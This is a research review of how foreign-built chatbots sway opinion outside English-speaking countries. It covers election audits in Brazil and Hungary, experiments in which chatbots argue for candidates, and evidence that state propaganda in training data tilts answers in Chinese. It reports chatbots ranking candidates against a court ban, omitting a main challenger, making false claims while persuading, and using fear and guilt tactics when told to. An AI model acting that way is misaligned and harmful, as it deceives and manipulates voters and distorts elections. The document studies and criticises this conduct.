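# How Globally Deployed Chatbots Influence Opinion in Non-English-Speaking Populations

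## What counts as influence, and who relies on chatbots built abroad

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. A few American and Chinese companies train most of the models in wide use, and people in nearly every other country rely on them. Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, the most common being Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A chatbot is foreign-built for a given user if a company outside that user's country trained its model. Researchers, election authorities and governments have begun to ask whether such chatbots change what people think, make their views more alike or erode local culture.

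In May 2026, five months before Brazil's presidential election, researchers at ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, opened free accounts on seven chatbots, six American and one Chinese, and asked them a dozen questions in Portuguese, including whom to vote for as president. *Boca de IA* (2026) reports that about 78% of the replies ranked or prioritised candidates in some way, which Brazil's electoral court had forbidden two months before the test. In an earlier test by the news agency AFP, described in The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas, who had ruled out running, and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options.

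One can claim that that reply is slanted, that it changes the view of a voter who reads it, or that such replies change public opinion in Brazil. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the three are easy to confuse.

### The answer, the user and the country

Researchers test chatbots for political lean with output audits. They ask a chatbot the same questions many times, because its answers can vary, and score the replies. They must also decide what counts as neutral, which is difficult. ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking, so a reply that declined to recommend anyone but listed the candidates by poll numbers would count. Other audits use a left-right scale. Agência FAPESP, the news service of a São Paulo research funder, reported on a test of 21 models in which 20 fell left of the scale's midpoint when they had no information about the user. *Language models and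 political bias* objects that most such scales come from British and American politics. A model could fall well to the left of an American midpoint and still be close to the Brazilian average. The paper instead compares four chatbots' answers with those Brazilians gave in a 2022 election survey, using 22 questions asked 50 times each.

A politically slanted answer may not change a voter's opinion, since the voter may already agree with it, distrust the chatbot, or only skim. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters probably see chatbots as neutral sources and so read them less critically. That is a reason to expect an effect, but confirming one requires measuring whether people's opinions change.

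A chatbot's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people consult it and whether it pushes them in the same direction (directional agreement). If one voter in ten consults a chatbot and each moves three points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, the national average moves by 0.3 points. If half of them move left and half move right, the average does not change, though the country may become more divided. In the same test of 21 models, every model shifted its answers towards the user's stated politics. A chatbot that behaves like this could affect many people without changing the average.

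### Where a model's leanings come from

Developers collect much of a model's training text from the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of web pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
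| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The shortage affects only some languages other than English. German and Japanese each have more than three times as many pages as expected from their numbers of speakers, while Arabic has about a sixth as many as expected.

Developers then tilt the training mix further towards English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the language mix for models that anyone can download. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identified the language of each one, which assumes that a model's output resembles its training data. English took a far larger share than it has on the web. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, an older Meta model whose published training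 mix was about 90% English, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one. Much less information is available about the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" without giving each language's share. The EU's form does not ask for shares, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

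When a chatbot has learned from little text in a language, the first sign is that it knows little about the place where the language is spoken, though it may be fluent and reason well. Takase and Honda tested a mid-sized version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, against a model a tenth of its size that had learned from a large amount of Japanese text. Qwen scored higher on school mathematics in Japanese, 76 to 60, but the smaller model scored higher on two of three tests of knowledge about Japan, one of them by 52 to 27. Across the models they compared, skill at mathematics and general reasoning rose with total training, while cultural knowledge rose with the amount of training on Japanese. A language's share of the training text cannot show whether a chatbot also brings in opinions from elsewhere.

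The next stage is post-training, in which the developer shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan the company filed with Brazil's electoral court in August, states that the model should have no agenda of its own, take an objective viewpoint by default, and not steer users by manipulation or by selective emphasis and omission. OpenAI applies these defaults across languages and jurisdictions. That is a reasonable policy, but somebody still has to judge which answers are objective, and the middle ground on abortion or land reform differs between São Paulo and San Francisco.

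The finished product can add system instructions and filters to the model. System instructions are standing text that the company, or another business building on its model, places before the user's message. Users normally never see this text. Filters may turn a reply into a refusal or a more neutral version. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different answers, and researchers who test only the model may see different answers from those the app gives its users.

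Last, many chatbots search the web before they answer, and their replies take on the slant of the sources they find. In ITS Rio's test, Meta AI drew on social media posts, and Perplexity drew on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. In one Perplexity reply, Flávio Bolsonaro led on Polymarket with about 44%, while President Lula led the first round in all four polls included in the same reply.

Because companies keep changing these layers, an audit goes out of date quickly. Meta AI ranked candidates in none of its replies in March and in all of them in May. ITS Rio thinks this may be because Meta replaced the underlying model in April. DeepSeek's share fell from 73% to 36%. These percentages are coarse because each chatbot was asked only about a dozen questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from none to all.

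### Routes from a chatbot to an opinion

Persuasion may be deliberate, as when a campaign, a government or an experimenter instructs a chatbot to argue for a position. OpenAI forbids campaigns from running public-facing chatbots on its service, but such a rule only restrains people who use that company's products and follow the rule.

More often, the influence is unintended. A user asks what a pension reform would do, and the chatbot gives longer or better-worded arguments for one side. Each such slant may be slight, but the user came for information and has no particular reason to be on guard.

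A chatbot can also influence voters by leaving out options, even if nothing it says is false or slanted. Voters cannot weigh an option they never see, and would find the omission hard to notice. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Liberties, a European civil liberties group, gave chatbots sets of political beliefs and asked which party fitted each set. ChatGPT gave match percentages to many parties, including some that were not standing, but never to Tisza, the main challenger to the governing Fidesz. In half the cases, it pointed users with Tisza's views to the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament. In Brazil, few of the chatbots mentioned the candidates with the lowest poll numbers.

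A chatbot can also influence how people word what they write. If someone asks for help with a letter to a newspaper and keeps a phrase the chatbot supplied, the chatbot has changed the letter, whether or not it has changed the writer's opinion. People may come to believe what they have signed, but that has to be tested separately.

A large effect by one of these routes is weak evidence that the others have large effects too. An experiment in which a chatbot argues as hard as it can shows roughly how large an effect is possible, but the effect of ordinary use may be much smaller.

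### How researchers measure a change of mind

The usual instrument is a scale. People state how far they agree with a proposition, from 0 to 100, before and after they use the chatbot. A random draw decides who gets the chatbot and who goes into a control group, which does something else. The control group is there because views drift anyway: there is news, and being asked twice makes people think. Suppose the chatbot group goes from 50 to 56 and the control group from 50 to 52. The attitude shift is the difference between the two changes:

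(56 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 4 points

The meaning of that 4 depends on what the control group did. If its members chatted about gardening, the figure measures the full effect of the political conversation, including exposure to new facts. If they read an article with the same facts, it measures only what the conversation added. The same four-point average can also come from everyone moving a little, or from eight people in a hundred moving fifty points and the rest not moving at all.

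Researchers need a follow-up survey some weeks later to tell whether the shift in opinion lasted. The share of the shift that remains is called persistence. If the gap between the groups has shrunk from 4 points to 1, persistence is 25%.

The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment set in Brazil's election. People who doubt the country's electoral institutions have a short AI-led conversation over WhatsApp that is meant to make them less likely to believe conspiracy theories. This design can show whether users' views change. But because the chatbot is meant to change minds, the results will apply to deliberate persuasion and hardly at all to what happens when someone asks ChatGPT an ordinary question.

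These tools work best on opinions. An opinion is a view about a specific thing, such as a candidate or a fuel tax, and new information can change it in an afternoon. A value is a general standard that a person applies to many such questions, for instance that children should obey their parents or that the state should leave people alone. Values change slowly, and a person can drop an opinion without giving up any of them. A four-point shift in opinion on a fuel tax is therefore not evidence that a foreign culture is displacing a local one. Researchers would need to track values and practices over years to show that.

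### Who uses which chatbots

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). India, its largest market outside the United States, had over 100 million weekly users in February, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Leads Global ChatGPT Use For Coding And Data Analysis*. Brazil was among the top three countries for weekly use in 2025 and sent about 140 million messages a day, Michelotti and Dourado report in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (2026). The European Union had 159 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026 and will now regulate ChatGPT as a very large search engine, The Next Web reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

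DeepSeek is popular in a quite different set of countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts its market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, where it is a domestic product, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Few people use it in North America and Europe. Price and access explain much of this pattern, since the chatbot is free, needs no credit card, and is available in places where American services face restrictions. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), it is also often the default on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The same article points out that few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI at all, so DeepSeek's large shares there represent a small number of users.

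The estimates are rough and a year old. Microsoft, which sells AI products, bases them on anonymised data from its own software, then adjusts for access to devices and for mobile use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). The adjustment presumably accounts for more of the figure where most people go online by phone.

Qwen's reach is harder to measure because some models built on it have other names. Of the four models adapted to Japanese that Takase and Honda tested, three were built on Qwen and one on Meta's Llama. Someone using a chatbot with a Japanese name may be getting answers from a model that Alibaba trained first and a Japanese developer trained further, but the chatbot would be counted as Japanese in a tally of apps.

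These users are still a minority of adults. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 27.5% in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. More people seem to use AI when it gets better at their language. Over three generations of models, the free version of ChatGPT scored 16, then 75, then 100 on South Korea's university entrance exam. The share of Koreans using AI rose from about 26% to 31% in the second half of 2025, though government programmes and a craze for AI-made cartoon portraits also helped.

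Some of these figures group people by language and others by region, and the resulting groups differ. Most Germans and French people do not speak English at home, but they live in the West and the web has plenty of text in their languages. India is outside the West, but many Indians write to chatbots in English. Studies often treat language and region as the same thing. Takase and Honda, explaining why translated test questions are biased, write of "English (or Western-centric) concepts" as if the terms were interchangeable. An experiment on Dutch voters is evidence about people whose first language is not English, but it is poor evidence about Egyptians, who live under a different political system and whose language has about a sixth of the web pages one would expect from its number of speakers.

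## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a position

Researchers test how far a chatbot can move opinion by instructing it to argue for a position, which probably has a larger effect than ordinary use does. Most participants in these experiments have been British or American, but one team ran conversations in Polish, another in Hebrew, and a Google DeepMind study included nearly 2,800 people in India.

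### Three national elections

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran much the same experiment before three elections. They recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 American presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 0–100 scale, chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. Half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead of an issue. The chatbot then supported one of the two candidates, chosen at random. In the standard version, its instructions included the participant's answers so that it could address that person's concerns.

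Participants in Poland talked to the chatbots in Polish, while the sample conversations from Canada are in English. Participants in Canada used one of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama or the Chinese DeepSeek, and those in Poland used GPT or DeepSeek. All of these models were built outside the participants' own countries.

In all three experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people whose chatbot supported one candidate with people whose chatbot supported the other. None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. The gap between the two groups includes the effects of both chatbots, so it is roughly twice the effect of one. The table shows this gap in the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate if the election were held that day.

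| Election | Candidate | Gap in vote share (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The change from before to after the conversation gives a better idea of each chatbot's effect. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

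People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved the most on the preference scale, partly because many supporters were already at the end of it. In Canada and Poland, the candidate's share rose by roughly 10 points among people who had planned to vote for the rival, according to the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the United States, a chatbot that agreed with supporters raised their stated likelihood of voting by two to three points. In Poland, this happened among Trzaskowski's supporters but not among Nawrocki's.

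Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,936 of the Americans again, an average of 41 days later, and found that about 34% of the shift in preference remained. The original shift was about three points on the 100-point scale, so about one point was left. They describe no follow-up in Canada or Poland, so it is unknown how much of the larger shifts there lasted.

The choice of model made no significant difference to persuasion in either Canada or Poland. DeepSeek argued for a Polish candidate about as effectively as GPT did. The Polish experiment had only 116 to 157 people for each combination of model, candidate and instructions, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, there is no sign that a model's country of origin matters much once someone has told it what to argue.

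Accounts differ on whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports in a press summary that they did, but Lin and colleagues write in the supplement to their article that they told the Americans the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. The supplement is the more direct source. If it is right, the American figures measure persuasion by a chatbot that participants thought was impartial, which is probably how many people see ChatGPT. People who expect bias may be harder to persuade, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates.

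### Why Canadians and Poles moved more

Averaged over the two candidates, the gap in vote share was 2.6 points in the United States, 9.1 in Canada and 7.9 in Poland. The effect was about three times as large outside the United States, but the Canadian result is evidence against the idea that chatbots are more persuasive in languages other than English.

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. Their best evidence comes from a fourth experiment, with 501 people in Massachusetts, on a local proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbot shifted support by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views. These were also Americans, in the same election season, so neither nationality nor language can explain why they moved so much more than the Americans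 who discussed Trump and Harris. In all the experiments, people who were more involved in politics moved less, which is also consistent with this explanation.

Results for a ballot proposal may not apply to candidates, and the Polish data give only weak support to the idea that unfamiliar candidates gain more. Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, had run for president before, and Karol Nawrocki had not. If familiarity were decisive, the chatbot arguing for Nawrocki should have had the larger effect, but its estimated effect was somewhat smaller. This does not rule out the explanation, because the intervals overlap widely and each chatbot was comparing the two men.

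Persuasion may also work differently where there are more than two serious parties, a possibility one reviewer raised. In Poland's first round, a voter could switch to a candidate with similar views, and in one sample conversation the chatbot encouraged this. It told a voter interested in Grzegorz Braun, a far-right candidate, that Nawrocki was also firm on immigration and had the backing to act on it. That switch is easier than one from Harris to Trump. But Lin and colleagues also asked the Polish participants how they would vote in a run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, and the results were similar. The effect on the preference scale, which offered only two candidates, was also two to three times the American one.

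The experiments also differed in topic and sample. All the Canadians and Poles discussed policy, whereas half of the Americans discussed the candidates' personal qualities, which changed preferences less. This can explain only a little of the gap, because the topic made no significant difference to how Americans said they would vote. The samples may explain more. Lin and colleagues recruited the Americans from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two companies that supply paid survey-takers. People who trusted AI more also changed their preferences more, so if the Polish and Canadian volunteers happened to trust AI more than the Americans did, that alone would have produced larger changes.

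The best-supported explanation for why persuasion differed across the three elections is how much people already knew, but three elections are too few to settle the matter. If this explanation is right, experiments on American presidential politics are a poor guide to the rest of the world. They underestimate how much chatbots can persuade people elsewhere, because most political questions in most countries get far less coverage than Donald Trump.

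### Five questions in Hebrew

Havin and Kleinman (2025) ran their whole study, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, in Hebrew on Telegram, an ordinary messaging app. In the main experiment, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat and whether the courts have too much power over the government. Each participant was then randomly assigned to chat with a GPT-4 chatbot, chat with another person, read paragraphs by a chatbot, or read paragraphs by a person, with 50 people in each group. Afterwards, they answered the same questions again.

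| Condition | Answers changed (%) | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a chatbot | 19.2 | 0.8 to 37.5 |
| Chat with a person | 23.6 | 3.8 to 43.3 |
| Text by a chatbot | 18.4 | 0.3 to 36.4 |
| Text by a person | 21.2 | 2.1 to 40.2 |

Havin and Kleinman conclude that the chatbot was persuasive, and about as persuasive as a human. The data support both conclusions only weakly. Every group was given arguments by either a chatbot or a person, so no group simply answered the questions twice. If 15% of answers would have changed anyway, the chatbot's contribution was about four percentage points. A share of changed answers cannot be negative and is above zero if even one person changes one answer, so the fact that the intervals exclude zero does not strengthen the evidence.

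The intervals are also very wide, partly because Havin and Kleinman chose a stricter standard than the usual 95%. Even at 95%, the interval for chatting with the chatbot would run from about 8% to 30%. The experiment would probably not have detected a difference if the chatbot were much less persuasive than a human, or somewhat more. A Bayesian test comparing the two chat conditions favoured "no difference" by only about three to one.

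A comparison within the groups provides better evidence. People changed their answers more often when their partner disagreed with them than when their partner agreed, and the pattern was strongest in the live chats. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who changes their answer after a disagreement has moved to the partner's side. This suggests that some real persuasion took place, but it doesn't show how much.

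The design does have one advantage, which is that it resembles an argument with an acquaintance more than a campaign. The chatbot had a name, an occupation and a randomly chosen set of opinions, and participants could discuss these with it in any order and for as long as they liked. Because the opinions were chosen at random, the chatbot did not push everyone the same way, so the experiment does not test whether chatbots could move the average opinion of Hebrew speakers.

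### India compared with Britain and the United States

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The topics were public policy, investment and food supplements. Some participants had at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Others talked to a chatbot that had the same goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments on them, so the comparison shows only what the conversation added.

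The chatbot's advantage over the cards depended on the subject. On policy, 46% of people who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale after talking to the chatbot that had no manipulative instructions, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. The figures were 62% and 35% for investment. For supplements they were 41% and 46%, so the chatbot was no better than the cards and may have been worse.

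These figures combine all three countries. Akbulut and colleagues also compared the countries on four outcomes for each subject: whether people's beliefs grew stronger, whether they changed sides, whether they agreed to a step such as signing a petition, and whether they gave part of their bonus payment to the cause or product. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in five of 12.

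On public policy and health, Indians were less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to agree to take a step and to commit money. This doesn't show that chatbots change behaviour more in India, because the comparisons between countries combined people who had talked to the chatbot with people who had only read cards. Suppose that 60% of Indians sign a petition after reading the cards and 65% after talking to the chatbot, while the figures for Britons are 30% and 40%. Indians would sign more often overall, even though the chatbot made a bigger difference in Britain. To show that the chatbot works differently in India, one would have to compare its advantage over the cards in each country.

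The difference could have other causes, including the topics discussed. Indians considered a national minimum wage, the rights of gig workers and replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, while Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid and facial recognition by the police. People in the two countries may also differ in how readily they agree to a researcher's request, or in how much the bonus is worth to them.

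The study is probably not evidence about Indian languages either. The Indian policy statements and arguments in the appendix are in English, and the method description mentions no other language, so the conversations were probably in English too. If so, the Indian participants were online workers comfortable discussing farm subsidies in English, who are a small and unusual part of the population. Still, if people who share a language with Britons and Americans respond this differently, researchers should not assume that British results hold for Hindi or Tamil speakers.

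### Experts against chatbots in Britain

The largest experiments took place in Britain. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and others, covered more than 77,000 surveys, 19 models, eight persuasive strategies and about 700 political issues, according to e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. The paper found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information its replies contained, and less on tailoring the message to the person or using a larger model.

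*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Participants exchanged typed messages with either a chatbot or a human for a median of 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

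| Persuader | Attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results. In a separate study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised about three times as much as canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity before.

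When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About 14% of the chatbots' effect remained, which is compatible with the 34% that Lin and colleagues found after only six weeks, though the issues and countries differ. Participants in both studies were paid to complete the conversation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot.

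### Many factual claims, some of them false

In the British experiments, the chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a chatbot that had to write short messages and wait about as long as a debater before sending them. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

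That experiment reduced the chatbot's speed, the length of its messages and the number of its claims all at once, so it cannot show which of the three mattered. Other evidence suggests that the number of claims did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When a statistical model included both claims and words, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words. These are correlations, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

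Lin and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by telling some chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use facts. This significantly weakened the chatbots' effect on candidate preference in both countries. In Canada, a conversation with a chatbot that argued for Poilievre raised his vote share by 7.2 points without this instruction and by 2.5 points with it. The effect on votes for Carney or either Polish candidate did not fall significantly, though the groups were small.

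Besides removing facts, the instructions forbade the chatbot to use reasoning or counterevidence of any kind. One reviewer of the article called them "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbot was left with metaphors, and in one sample conversation it compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a gardener. The experiment therefore shows that arguments and evidence persuade better than metaphors, but it cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning.

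Several other techniques mattered little. In Poland, neither telling the chatbot not to tailor its arguments to the person nor replacing the researchers' detailed advice on persuasion with a bare instruction to argue for one candidate had a significant effect. The second result suggests that a campaign would not need much skill to get a persuasive chatbot in Polish. In the DeepMind study, the explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of policy replies containing a manipulative tactic from 9% to 30%, but participants were no more likely to change their views on policy. They changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt.

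Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots that gave the most information also gave the most misinformation, presumably because a chatbot that has to keep producing claims runs out of well-supported ones. People did not seem to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

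Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the left-leaning one. They checked the claims with another AI system that could search the web, and compared its judgements with those of a politically balanced group of people. To test whether the gap was specific to one model, they collected opening replies from 12 models. The models varied widely in accuracy, but the case for Trump was consistently less accurate than the case for Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, two political communication researchers who reviewed the article, attribute the gap to imbalances in the models' knowledge. The fact-checkers might lean left, but the comparison with the balanced group makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

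The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive than the more accurate ones. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The danger is that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones.

This could matter more in languages with little text online. Chatbots tend to have less information about the places where those languages are spoken, as Takase and Honda found for Japan, so a chatbot arguing about politics there would have fewer true claims to draw on. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, and the chatbot keeps making claims at the same rate, it could be less accurate without being less persuasive. None of these experiments tests this.

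### Languages and regions without evidence

Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier experiments relied mainly on American and British participants. *The levers of political persuasion* drew on more than 77,000 surveys in Britain, while fewer than 2,200 people talked with a chatbot in the Polish and Hebrew experiments combined, nearly all of them Poles. Poland is a European Union member with a competitive press and plenty of text online, and Israel is a rich country with high internet use. None of these experiments took place in Africa, an Arab country, Latin America or East Asia, and the one in India was probably in English.

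The University of Virginia's WhatsApp experiment in Brazil will add evidence in Portuguese, from a realistic setting but on a narrow question. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns in India and Brazil already rely heavily on messaging apps, where a chatbot could take part more naturally than in door-to-door canvassing in Ohio.

Running these experiments in more countries would help, but it would not by itself show whether language matters, because Poles and Americans, for example, also differ in their candidates, their media and their trust in AI. A better test would recruit people fluent in two languages, randomly assign each person to one of them, and have the same chatbot argue the same case. Any difference in how much the two groups' opinions changed would then come from the language of the conversation, including any differences in what the chatbot said in each language.

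## Political answers that change with the language of the question

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Without such an instruction, a chatbot may still answer a political question differently in different languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked a chatbot made by the French company Mistral whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In English, it replied that there was no credible evidence of such a petition, but in Mandarin it said that millions had signed and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

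A language effect is a difference between a model's answers to the same question in two languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace part of this effect to government control of the news. They argue that a government that controls the press shapes much of the political text in its language, and that models trained on this text reproduce its slant when prompted in that language. They test parts of this argument in six studies, five on China and one across 37 other countries.

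### Chinese state text in the training data

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends newspapers scripted articles to print. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central directives, and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. Both sets are state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates and that many outlets republish.

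AI companies keep most details of their training data secret, so the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open dataset drawn from Common Crawl that contains nearly 190 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by counting the five-word sequences they shared. Two documents with 100 distinct sequences each would match if they shared at least 20. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%.

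About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about that rate, while those naming political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the name. The 24.0% figure applies only to the keyword with the highest rate, though Lin and Blachez describe it as almost a quarter of all content about Chinese leaders and institutions.

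Waight and colleagues found that CulturaX has 12 times as many documents matching state text as documents matching text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The ratio is 41 if only pages from the Wikipedia site itself are counted, but that overstates the difference because state text is still counted wherever someone has copied it.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages by site in a different open dataset and found that state media made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. Removing every state media site from a model's training data would therefore leave most of the state text in place, because it has spread to ordinary web pages.

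A match does not show how a page uses the text. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, and even a page that quoted an article to mock it could count as a match. Commercial developers may also have filtered out matching pages before training.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had learned from state text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each of the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of that text, then checked whether the models supplied the rest, allowing for small differences in wording and punctuation. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to produce ten particular words in order unless they appeared repeatedly in its training data, so these models very probably learned from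 text that contained the phrases.

The percentages do not measure how much state text the models learned from, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to memorise. The test also cannot show the source of a phrase, which a model may have learned from a quotation in a foreign newspaper.

### Training a model on state text

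A model can learn from state text without its answers changing noticeably. The direct test would be to train two copies of a commercial model, one with state text and one without, but outside researchers can't afford this and don't know the companies' methods. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2, a Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese, and continued its training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They made three versions:

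- one learned from scripted news;
- one learned from articles on similar topics and dates that the state controlled but had not scripted;
- one learned from general Chinese web pages, excluding both kinds of news.

Every version then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra Chinese text.

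Training on general web pages, unscripted news or scripted news made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the version trained on general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

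Scripted news also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was largest in languages whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese: traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean.

One of the journal's referees objected that a small model will repeat propaganda if its extra training contains almost nothing else, whereas commercial models learn from state text mixed with neutral and critical text. Llama 2 also received the new documents late in its training, when documents tend to have more influence. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. But neither objection explains why scripted news had a larger effect than the other texts, since all three versions received the same number of new documents at the same stage. State text can evidently cause a pro-government slant, but how much of ChatGPT's slant comes from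 state text is unknown.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer came from, then chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the Chinese question. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, about what random guessing would produce. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 was simply more positive in Chinese, or that translation made its answers seem more positive.

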